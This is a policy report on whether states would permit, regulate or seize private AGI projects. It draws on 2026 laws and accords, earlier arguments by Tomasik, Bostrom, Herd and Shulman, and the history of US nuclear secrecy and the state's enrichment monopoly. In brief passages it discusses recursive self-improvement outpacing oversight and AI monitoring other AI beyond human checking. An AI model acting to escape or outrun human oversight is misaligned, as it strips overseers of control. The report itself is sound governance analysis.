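# Would governments allow private groups to build AGI? State control, security concerns and the race they produce

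## What the question asks, and who builds advanced AI today

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies are closer to building one than any government is, and some openly say this is their goal. This report asks whether governments would let them finish. A system that could do the work of any scientist, programmer or military planner would matter to armies and intelligence services at least as much as to paying customers. Governments have often tried to control technologies with military or intelligence uses.

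In this report, a private group is any developer that no government owns or runs. The term covers very large companies, nonprofits, and handfuls of people who download someone else's model and train it further.

### What counts as AGI

The definition above is one of several, and they do not all describe the same system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) requires only that AI do most cognitive work as well as humans, and adds that such a system could do most economically valuable remote jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated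 adult as the standard. It measures how far AI is from that standard with test batteries that psychologists use on people, divided into ten abilities that each count for a tenth of the score.

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, coined the term "AGI" in 2001 without knowing that another writer, Gubrud, had already coined it. The paper opens with the complaint that people still cannot tell how close AGI is because they have no clear way to measure it.

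These definitions matter because a government that wanted to forbid private AGI would have to decide which systems to forbid. The definitions disagree about the systems likely to arrive first, which would do most jobs well and a few badly. California's lawmakers avoided this problem by regulating models according to how much computation was used to train them. Their 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later adjustments to the model. Under the law, anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". In ordinary use the phrase is looser and means an organisation that trains models at or near the best performance yet reached. A fixed number becomes outdated sooner than this looser sense, and the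 legislature seems to have expected that, because from 2027 a state department must recommend every year whether to change the definitions.

Superintelligence is a further step, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that President Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An official statement about super intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot.

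Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, and the term also covers the chips and data centres that supply that power. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer's help, so anyone trying to steal or seize a model would target its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

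### Four separate permissions

"May a private group build AGI?" runs together at least four questions, and a state can answer them differently.

Research means hiring scientists, trying ideas on small models and publishing what works. Training is the long, expensive computation that produces the weights of a full-sized model. A group may be free to do research but still need permission to train, much as a chemist may study explosives without having the right to manufacture them by the tonne.

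Release is a third matter, and governments have reason to treat its two forms very differently. A company can sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, so it can quickly cut off a customer, or the whole service, if an official tells it to. It can also publish the weights, but once thousands of people have copied them, no government order can recall them. Casper and colleagues observe that the risks of published weights spread across borders irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards with relative ease.

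Another question is whether the group keeps control of the system, which means continuing to decide what it is for, who may use it, and whether to use it to build its own successor. This question arises even if the group never releases the system. A company could train an AGI, show it to nobody outside, and use it for its own research.

The California law treats these steps differently, but leaves the decision about each to the company. It requires no licence for training. When a frontier developer makes a new model available to outsiders, it must publish a transparency report at the same time or earlier. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Normally every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the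 catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

A government might permit research and training but ban the publication of weights. It might also let a company build AGI, or even help it do so, and then insist on the final say over its use. The AGI would then be privately built but state-controlled. States have most reason to refuse companies permission to keep control, because whoever controls the system holds the power it brings. People who confidently say that governments would allow private AGI are often talking only about training.

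### How far a state can go

Between leaving a company alone and owning it, governments have a good many instruments.

| Form of control | What the state does | Which permission it limits most |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Asks companies for promises, with no legal penalty for breaking them | None, formally |
| Licensing | Requires its approval before a group trains or releases a model | Training, release |
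| Export control | Requires a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons | Release abroad |
| Compulsory orders | Tells a named company what to supply, stop or hand over | Release, keeping control |
| Part ownership | Acquires shares in a company, perhaps with votes | Keeping control |
| Nationalisation | Takes ownership and control of a company or industry | Keeping control |
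| State monopoly | Reserves the work for itself and its contractors | All four |

The rows are in rough order from light to heavy. A small non-voting shareholding may constrain a company far less than an export rule that cuts it off from its foreign customers.

A state also doesn't have to pick just one row. In *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might come to control AI companies, Cheng and Katzke use that name for a gradual process in which a government adds one lever of control after another while the companies remain private. They forecast that the US government will meet nearly all its security concerns by combining such levers, and will turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort. If they are right, it will be hard to tell regulating a company from running it, and there may be no clear date on which the state took over. *Whether governments will control AGI is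 important and neglected* also treats outright nationalisation as too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI comes soon, and adds informal influence to the list of means, through which a president can sometimes get a chief executive to change course without a statute.

At the end of 2026 federal policy in the United States rests heavily on the first row of the table. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The accord set no deadlines, but the signatories agreed to some in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to have an internal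 team that monitors model safety and an external auditor under contract. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are to follow by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The federal government took a harder line in June 2026, when it issued an order against Anthropic.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

Private American companies lead in advanced AI, and Chinese developers of open-weight models are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

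The ranking of the leaders changes quickly and depends on the measure used. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a different Artificial Analysis score, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 58, Kimi got 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both got 53. Companies, not government laboratories, made every model in both comparisons.

Published scores also cover only the models that companies have chosen to sell. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Officials and others who watch releases therefore see the frontier with a delay. A state that tried to step in just before a company finished an AGI would need information from inside the company to know when to act.

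Casper and colleagues reported in mid-2026 that new AI systems had abruptly increased the number of real security flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold. Models had outperformed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse. Frontier developers were increasingly using AI to oversee other AI internally, including in safety testing, to the point where human staff may struggle to check that oversight. States have long regarded breaking into computers and making weapons as their own business, so AI can get their attention before it becomes AGI.

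### Why the atomic bomb is a poor match

AGI is most often compared to the atomic bomb, but the two differ in an important way, because the US government led the bomb's development from early on and never had to take the finished weapon from anyone. The government paid for the bomb during the Second World War, and the army ran the project. Companies and universities worked under contract, and no firm had a bomb of its own or customers waiting for one.

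Private companies developed advanced AI before governments did, using their own money. Cheng and Katzke estimate that the frontier industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They conclude that the industry resembles neither nuclear research nor any industry that a state has nationalised before. Casper and colleagues found that revenue from frontier models had risen by more than 400% in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the yearly output of one of the world's thirty largest economies.

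A government that wanted the control over advanced AI that the US government had over the atomic bomb in 1945 would have to take it from the owners and staff who already have it, and from customers who have built their work around the product. Unlike a bomb, AI also has many uses. A model that can find the flaw in a power station's software is usually the same one an accountant uses to tidy a spreadsheet, so it is hard to write a rule against the first ability without affecting the second. These obstacles make state control much harder but not impossible, and a government that was frightened enough might still impose it.

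### Two answers

One answer is that states would not let private groups finish building AGI. On this view, governments have been slow to act because they do not yet believe the companies' stated aims. Once officials understand what a company is about to possess, they will block the project or seize it, because no state willingly lets a private body acquire power that rivals its own. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization* said they were puzzled that anyone assumes private corporations will be allowed to make decisions that effectively determine the future.

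According to the rival answer, governments may well step in, but this would not stop AGI. A government alarmed enough to halt a company would also recognise how valuable the technology is. It would then start its own programme or leave the work to a few large firms it trusts, and other governments would notice and do the same. The first answer implies that a private race to AGI would eventually meet a barrier, whereas the second implies that blocking private groups would change who builds AGI, and perhaps how carefully, while the race continued between states and the firms they favour.

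## The argument that states would stop or seize private AGI projects

The expectation that states would step in is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, called AI a national-security threat and thought that only very naive militaries would let private research on it go on indefinitely. At some point, Tomasik wrote, the US military would confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, if the military wasn't already ahead of them in secret. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

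1. AGI would shift the balance of power between states, and between a state and any company that held it.
2. Powerful states guard that balance.
3. Officials will recognise AGI for what it is in time to act.
4. Governments have the means to stop a private project or take it over.
5. So they will not leave AGI in private hands.

Seth Herd accepts most of this argument in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 post. Herd expects governments to pursue AGI and try to keep others from getting it, but leaves open whether they will act soon enough to limit the number of AGI projects. Herd had met people working on AI safety who were certain that government would not intervene in time to matter, and others who were just as certain that it would.

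### What AGI would do to the balance of power

Better weapons do not usually overturn the balance between leading militaries, because a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made this point about drones. They expected AI to matter because it could speed up research itself. They were concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, and progress in every other technology accelerates too.

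If AI made research twenty times faster, a six-month lead would equal ten years of research at the old pace. Shulman and Armstrong argued that a lead that large is much more likely than any single new weapon to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. They concluded that states would have strong incentives to advance AI research and to keep any system capable of starting an intelligence explosion under government control.

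The reasoning depends on how large the speed-up is and how quickly anyone could turn designs into working weapons, which still takes factories and tests. AGI might also change something other than the ranking of great powers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities within reach of more people. A government that expected AGI to give its holder a decisive lead would want to hold it, while one that mostly feared the spread of weapons skills might leave a company in charge, provided the weights stayed secure.

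*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that governments have brought every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that materially alters state power under their authority "in national security applications". That last phrase limits the claim a good deal. In telecommunications, one of the paper's own examples, private firms built the technology and governments later regulated it. Governments eventually required the firms to give them access for security purposes, so they got what they wanted without having to run the firms themselves.

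Herd describes a more uneven record, in which governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, slowed missile technology somewhat, and tried and failed to control cryptography. That record makes it safer to predict that states will try to control AGI than that they will succeed.

### Whether officials would recognise it in time

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance of it arriving soon, the agencies would probably start watching, and a state could then promptly nationalise any project that had made enough progress. In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan (2023) quotes the passage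 and calls it politically naive, not least because it assumes that technology firms do not already have close ties to national-security agencies. If they do, a government may see little need to confiscate something it already has access to. Tomasik also allowed for this, and ended with a softer forecast than confiscation, that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google".

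For years, government agencies' silence about private AGI projects puzzled people who took AGI seriously. If a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, or a tool that could break into any computer in the world, one would expect officials to intervene within a week. Several companies announced that they were building AGI, which might eventually be able to break into any computer and do much else, yet governments treated them like any other exciting technology company.

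Officials may have taken the announcements for marketing. They often hear grand plans from companies, such as colonies on Mars, private money to replace the dollar, or almost free fusion power. They usually deal with the part that exists, such as the rocket launches or the tax evasion, and ignore the rest, which is sensible unless one of the plans succeeds. Some officials may also have expected AGI to come gradually, without giving any one company a dominant position, so that there would be no single project to seize.

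Military opinion has since shifted. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the site of the US Marine Corps University, says that strategists and military experts could laugh at AI futurists until quite recently. A few officers were ahead of their colleagues. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a master's thesis by a US Army major, treated artificial superintelligence as a military revolution, though one thesis is little evidence of wider opinion in the army. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) described a US national AI project as a prominently discussed path. In the same year, however, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that private companies were still developing powerful AI with very little government oversight, and added that experts disagreed about how likely Washington was to bring the work into one project under its direct control.

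The federal order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that Washington will now act against a frontier developer. But an official can worry that today's models help hackers without believing that any company is about to build AGI. Herd had noticed this gap between concern about AI and recognition of AGI in 2025, when the government's security measures on AI seemed to be based on AI's usefulness as ordinary military technology.

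To act in time, officials have to judge both that AGI is possible soon and that a particular company is close to it, which is hard to tell from released models alone. But if a government seizes a company five years too soon, it gets some chips and some employees, many of whom may resign.

Herd still gives reasons to expect governments to recognize AGI's importance. If progress stays fairly steady, evidence will accumulate before AGI arrives, and people pay attention to things that might kill them or make them rich. National-security staff, whose job is to think about the balance of power, will probably see it before elected politicians do. These are good reasons to think governments will recognize this eventually, but they are much weaker evidence about whether that will happen a year before a company builds AGI or a year after. The premise about timing therefore remains the weakest of the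 four.

### Whether governments could do it

Herd thinks existing US law is broad enough for the government to take control of AGI as a military technology. The legal support for this is thin, because Herd disclaims legal expertise and relied partly on summaries from two chatbots, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5. Herd argues more persuasively that governments write new laws and orders quickly once they believe they face an unprecedented crisis.

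Running a seized project takes technical skill as well as legal power. Tomasik conceded that the US government is generally slow and incompetent with computers, but pointed to the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as exceptions. He took the atomic bomb, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as signs that the government achieves technical breakthroughs when it tries hard. Sam Altman, who later headed OpenAI, agreed that governments could outspend any company.

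Pay is one obstacle to a government taking over a frontier AI developer. AMC Insights (2026), in a comparison of AI treaties with arms control, put the salaries of inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The government would have to match such pay, find people willing to work for less, or leave the staff with their employer and direct the employer. The last option is by far the easiest, and it looks more like a partnership than a confiscation.

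### Three ways a project might escape

Tomasik listed three ways a private project might avoid nationalisation: its capability could leap too suddenly for anyone to foresee, it could stay hidden long enough, or its developers could move to a country where they are safe from takeover. In 2013 a reader could picture such a project as a few programmers in an office. Frontier projects today fill enormous data centres, which affects each of these possibilities differently.

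**A sudden leap.** In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a leap of this kind requires each generation of AI to design a successor that is better by at least some fixed ratio, δ. A hundredfold improvement then takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 49 if each is 10% better than the last. At one generation a month, a government would have about four years to notice, but at one a day it would have seven weeks. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, which would prevent a leap. If a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the process levels off about 21% above where it began.

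As long as each generation of AI needs a long training run on a large stock of chips, progress cannot reach one generation a day. It could if AI were able to improve itself mainly through better software, without a new training run from scratch. Knowing where the data centres are would then give a government little protection, since the leap could happen inside a building that everyone knows about.

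The company would also have to use its lead before the authorities intervened. Herd thinks the take-off would have to be quite fast to escape a determined government that has the laboratory's staff and leaders within its borders. A sudden leap is therefore possible, but it would require fast improvement, inattentive officials, and a system able to protect its owners within weeks.

Early writers thought an AGI project would be easy to hide. Bostrom wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer, and some of it just pen and paper. That is still true of small experiments, but not of training a frontier model. A home computer with a good graphics card, working at 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 30,000 years to reach the threshold in California's law, 10²⁶ operations.

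Shulman and Armstrong raised a more careful version of the worry. Nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. To verify an agreement, inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every country that signed it. The hardware has since become far more conspicuous, because a company building a frontier-scale data centre can hardly buy the chips, secure the electricity or put up the building in secret.

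A data centre's purpose is much easier to hide than the data centre itself. As AMC Insights points out, the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding sarin is therefore enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds a data centre still has to judge whether the models inside are dangerous. An established company could hide an AGI project by running it in a building it had openly declared. Herd imagines a clever chief executive who claims to be cooperating while concealing how far the work has got, and thinks this would eventually fail against a determined government. However, the deception might not have to last long if the project was nearly finished.

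Small groups could also start from an open-weight model and train it further on a modest number of machines. They would be hard to find, but they would start some months behind the leaders and would probably not reach AGI first. Bostrom notes that a state can keep track of the leading project by watching only the few with the most resources, but would have to watch everyone to prevent all work. A government that wants to seize the leading project therefore needs much less surveillance than one that wants to enforce a complete ban.

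A company facing a shutdown or seizure might try to move to a friendly country. Its engineers can fly there, and a trained model's weights can be carried on a storage drive. But the new host must supply another data centre, with chips that the company's home government may refuse to export. Tomasik suspected that other countries would block the move anyway, much as they cooperate against terrorism.

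A simpler obstacle is that the host is also a state, and if states do not leave AGI in private hands, the host has the same reasons to seize it. A small country that wanted the company might offer better terms, perhaps a partnership with considerable freedom, but the company would depend on that country for electricity, permission to operate and protection from larger countries. Moving abroad is the least convincing of Tomasik's three escapes for a project of today's size, although the attempt could easily leave a different government in control.

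### Why officers at West Point did not expect a ban

In a footnote, Chalmers reports discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI, or of something beyond it, because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. For the US government, a Chinese system, for example, would be far more dangerous than an American one.

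This was a conversation, with no vote and no mention of policymakers, and it took place before frontier developers like today's existed. Its reasoning has held up better than its evidence. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) recorded a similar reply to proposals to slow AI through regulation, namely that competition between jurisdictions would defeat them.

This is a good objection to a ban, because a government that halts all AGI work at home while its rivals continue gives up whatever lead it had. It doesn't apply to seizure, because the work continues under another owner. An officer who fears that China will build AGI first has no reason, on that ground, to oppose a Pentagon takeover of the American project, and may well welcome it. The officer could even accept a ban on private work, provided a government programme continued. Tomasik quoted the West Point footnote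 and still thought that governments might impose moratoria on private development once they recognised the problem.

The objection regains some force if the seizure is clumsy. Suppose a takeover sets the project back by *d* months, and the nearest foreign rival is *L* months behind. The country that seizes the project still finishes first unless *d* is greater than *L*, in which case it has given its rival the lead, much as a ban would have done. Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the leading American models, so a takeover that drove out half the staff could easily delay the project too long. Officials who reason like the West Point group would have grounds to prefer pressure, contracts and supervision to taking the project by force.

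They also assumed that an AGI serves whoever builds it. Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI might cause a catastrophe by accident, which would threaten everyone, wherever the system was built. A government convinced of this would be less reassured by building AGI first and would have more reason to seek an agreement with its rivals to stop or slow down. Such an agreement would answer the West Point objection, since the foreign power would be holding back too. But each side would have to trust the other to comply, and Shulman and Armstrong warned that a side that secretly built AGI might become strong enough to withstand any punishment.

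### Control that starts before any legal act

A government can begin to take control long before it passes a law or sends a formal order. Herd describes a scenario in which a couple of men visit each of the leading AI companies and say, apologetically, that their bosses would like them to follow the company's progress on AGI. They explain that the request is unofficial and that everyone would surely prefer to keep Congress and the president out of it. If a company hesitated, they would probably mention the laws on exporting military technology, and Herd thinks it would be foolish to reply "see you in court".

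Herd doubts that the intelligence agencies would send people into private AGI projects, because of well-founded worries about their past behavior inside the United States. Other parts of the executive branch, or the armed forces, could claim a legitimate interest because AGI would affect so much of their work. Their representatives could observe at first, then advise, then steer, pressing harder as AGI seemed closer, with a formal takeover only at the end, if at all.

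If this is how it goes, timing becomes less of a problem. A handful of officials who believe in AGI enough to visit the company can get a view from inside it, even if Congress and the president don't believe in AGI. Herd offers the scene as a conjecture, and it has obvious weak points. Visitors with no legal powers see only what the company chooses to show them, and they need enough technical knowledge to tell whether it matters.

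Much would also depend on which officials were involved. Herd quotes Dave Kasten, who divides America's national-security officials into at least two kinds. Some are the cautious people who have managed nuclear deterrence for decades. Others are more like those behind the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to support Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had cut off their funding. An informal arrangement could give either kind influence over an AGI project without a judge or legislator knowing.

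## Nuclear technology: how a state monopoly was made and partly undone

People who predict that governments will take AGI out of private hands often cite nuclear technology. Universities produced the early ideas and companies did much of the building, but the state ended up owning the result. From 1946, American companies could not own nuclear weapons, reactors or reactor fuel. Congress let them own reactors from 1954 and fuel from 1964, but kept weapons for the state.

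The government wanted to control fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), the plants that produce it, and the knowledge of how to make and use it. It kept much tighter control of the material and the plants than of the knowledge.

### Szilard's patent and the man from ICI

One of the earliest attempts to put nuclear energy under state control came from a private inventor. In June 1934 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases another particle that strikes the next. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on the history of the bomb, Szilard wanted to prevent harmful use of the idea and offered the patent to the British government for free so that secrecy law would cover it. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, but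 the Admiralty accepted in February 1936, and the patent stayed secret until 1949.

The Archive calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb, which is too generous. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, and Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His worked example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium and depended on a kind of double neutron that nobody had observed. It could not have made a bomb, and probably not a working reactor.

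So the War Office had decent grounds for its refusal. Szilard himself wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. At about the same time, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling the withdrawal. An official who dismissed the patent would have been right at the start of December but wrong by the end of January. Officials judging when a private AGI project has become serious could face a similarly abrupt change.

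Scientists imposed secrecy sooner than governments did, and it partly backfired. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes how American physicists agreed in April 1940 to stop publishing papers that might help Germany build a bomb. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, looked through foreign journals and found nothing on fission, and no recent papers by the best-known people in the field. He concluded that American research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet uranium bomb, and by October a Soviet project had a leader.

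In Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) supplied the director and much of the expertise for a nuclear project that the state controlled. ICI was already working on nuclear energy with the physicist Hans Halban in 1941, and the Wellcome Collection's *MAUD Committee* file covers the negotiations that the government's scientific committee on uranium held with them both. The government then placed the work in its Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, under the cover name Tube Alloys. *The British Mission* recounts that officials recruited W. A. Akers from ICI to lead the work technically. Tube Alloys later paid universities and businesses for research, and the NDA Archives, which hold records of Britain's nuclear sites, single out ICI among them.

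Britain kept the project but could not finish it. Brown writes that Tube Alloys made no worthwhile progress, and that the responsible minister, Sir John Anderson, warned Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the plants needed to make fissile material. The United States was able to build them.

### How the contractor model worked

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, began in August 1942, and its contractors worked in army plants and laboratories across a dozen states. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, notes that this was the first time strict government information controls covered many employees of private corporations and universities.

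On the day of the Hiroshima attack, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, explained two further controls. The governments involved had secured the uranium ore, and everyone working on the project in the United States, Britain and Canada, in science or industry, had to assign all rights in any related invention to their government.

Contractors contributed managers, engineers and experience of running large factories, but could not keep the plant, the product or the patents. Their staff retained what they had learned but could not legally talk about it. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army in January 1947, it kept this arrangement and wrote its own security rules into each company's contract.

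The government was just as careful with inventions on paper. Between November 1944 and December 1946, officials filed 25 patent applications for Manhattan Project inventions, gave them serial numbers, and kept the documents in sealed packages outside the Patent Office. In 1950, Commission staff took the packages to the Patent Office, opened them for inspection, resealed them before witnesses and took them away. The Patent Office finally received them in June 1979. The Department of Energy, which had by then taken over the nuclear programme, abandoned all 25 applications because the law does not allow patents on weapons, but it kept their contents secret.

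Even the reactor, which had obvious civilian uses, took a decade to patent. Enrico Fermi and Szilard applied for the main American patent on it in December 1944 and received it in May 1955, according to *Atomic Patents*, by the historian Wellerstein. The next year, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told Szilard that the Patent Office would allow another of his applications, "Chain Reactions", but that he could not have the patent until the government declassified it.

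### The 1946 Act and information that is secret from birth

The wartime controls rested on contracts and the emergency, so Congress needed a law to continue them in peacetime. The first draft, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, was surprisingly liberal about knowledge. It was meant to foster independent private research and the free exchange of basic science, and would have relied on the existing Espionage Act to protect technical details. The bill was strict about physical things from the start. It prohibited private ownership of fissile material and of the facilities that used it, and transferred patents on the use of such material to the new commission, with compensation for the inventors.

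Over the next four months the senators turned against openness. Early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, also told them that the Espionage Act did not stop private people from passing on militarily valuable information they had discovered themselves.

Their answer was a new legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, except what the commission decides can be published without harming national defence and security. Information in every other field is free until an official classifies it, but nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it. People therefore came to call it "born classified".

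Some members of the House wanted to go further and return the whole project to the army for five years. The bill survived one crucial vote there by a margin of nine, and President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The senators wrote in their report that secrecy gave only temporary protection, which was weakening by the day. They described the secrets as matters of science that other nations "can and will discover", and saw continued research as the way to stay ahead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years after the report.

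Because atomic information was secret from birth, the commission also had to review each of the hundreds of thousands of wartime documents it inherited before releasing them, and more than a year passed before much came out. In August 1948 it lifted secrecy from most physical and biological research, but not from work on fission, weapons, or the properties of the heaviest elements. Since those elements include uranium and plutonium, nobody could work openly on a reactor.

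### How companies got back into power generation

By 1953 industry wanted access to reactor technology, and the case for the monopoly looked weaker. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar association committee on atomic energy, told Congress that the fright of 1945 had led the country to close off an entire science. He said it would never have considered doing this for electronics, chemicals or aircraft, which mattered just as much to security. The commission's director of classification, J. G. Beckerly, conceded that there was no point in withholding reactor data that other countries had already published.

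President Eisenhower asked for a new law in February 1954, arguing that the old restrictions assumed an American monopoly on atomic weapons that no longer existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence. A company could also see certain categories of Restricted Data if it accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. The commission's *12th report*, from this period, recorded rising numbers of applications for both licences and access to classified information.

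Congress left the government with a good deal of control. Nobody could patent an invention useful only in atomic weapons. Anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy had to report it to the commission or apply for a patent within 90 days. The commission could declare an important patent to be "affected with the public interest" and license it to others, with a reasonable royalty for the owner. The maximum penalty for passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States was death.

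The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, which caused a problem for the new industry. The commission was by now releasing old reactor documents in bulk, but a new idea about reactors was still secret as soon as somebody thought of it. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress in 1957 that outsiders dared to publish only what they knew to be stale.

In 1964 Congress also allowed private ownership of fissile material. By 1973 the country had 29 nuclear power plants, but all of them depended on the state to enrich their uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that fissions easily, and most power reactors need 2–4%. *Supplying enriched uranium* (Abajian and Fishman, 1973) pointed out that all the country's enriched uranium still came from three government plants. For two decades these plants had also been practically the only source for the non-communist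 world.

The government had good reason to keep control of enrichment. The same process that enriches uranium to 3% for a power station can enrich it to 90% for a bomb, so a company that owned an enrichment plant would have had the hardest part of a weapons programme. Companies could own reactors and their fuel without coming close to that capability.

### The centrifuge, and why size mattered

The three government plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they get through slightly more often. Each stage enriches the gas very little, so the gas must pass through a very long series of them.

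Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion takes at least about 1,700 stages. The ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium must rise about 1,280-fold, and each stage multiplies it by at most 1.0043, so the minimum number of stages is log 1,280 / log 1.0043. The plant at Paducah, Kentucky, filled 30 buildings on 74 acres. At full capacity, the three diffusion plants together drew 6,000 megawatts, enough for Philadelphia, San Francisco and Denver combined.

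Hardly any company could have afforded an enrichment plant, and nobody could have hidden one. A state monopoly on enrichment was therefore fairly easy to keep, regardless of any legal restrictions on ideas.

The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that throws heavier molecules towards the wall, threatened to change this. In 1960 the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe published results from a light, simple design with a separation factor of 1.1 to 1.2. By the same formula, that lowers the minimum to between 40 and 75 stages. Each centrifuge handles very little gas, so a plant needs many of them side by side, but the plant uses only 10–15% as much electricity as a diffusion plant of similar capacity.

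The commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to develop a centrifuge based on Soviet work, and soon learned how little skill and manpower the design required. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the technology, made every component and ran a working set of linked centrifuges within 15 months.

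The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) told the White House in a letter that a technically advanced country could make 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year in a secret plant on less than an acre of land. The plant would cost about $31 million to build and need 309 workers, only 21 of them technical. Better machines would halve both the cost and the workforce. The commission thought hiding such a plant "should present no problems".

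In 1960 several American companies asked to start work on the centrifuge. The commission could not simply refuse, because private firms in western Europe had done much of the recent research, and American policy was to win the world market in nuclear technology. It opened some of its data to companies that accepted its security rules. In April 1961 it declared that the rules applied to any company working on centrifuges, even one that had never asked for government data.

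Once its own contractors were well ahead of private industry, the commission had less to gain from sharing. From 30 June 1964 it closed its new centrifuge data to companies. This also helped it press Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge work secret, which it could hardly do while giving data to industry at home. It still let two private ventures continue classified laboratory research with their own money. One belonged to General Electric and Allied Chemical, the other to W. R. Grace and a firm called Electro-Nucleonics.

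The policy seems to have hardened after that. Abajian and Fishman, both at Electro-Nucleonics, wrote in 1973 that the commission had reversed an earlier ban on private involvement in enrichment technology. Seven companies, including theirs, now had access to enrichment secrets and had been invited to build the next plants.

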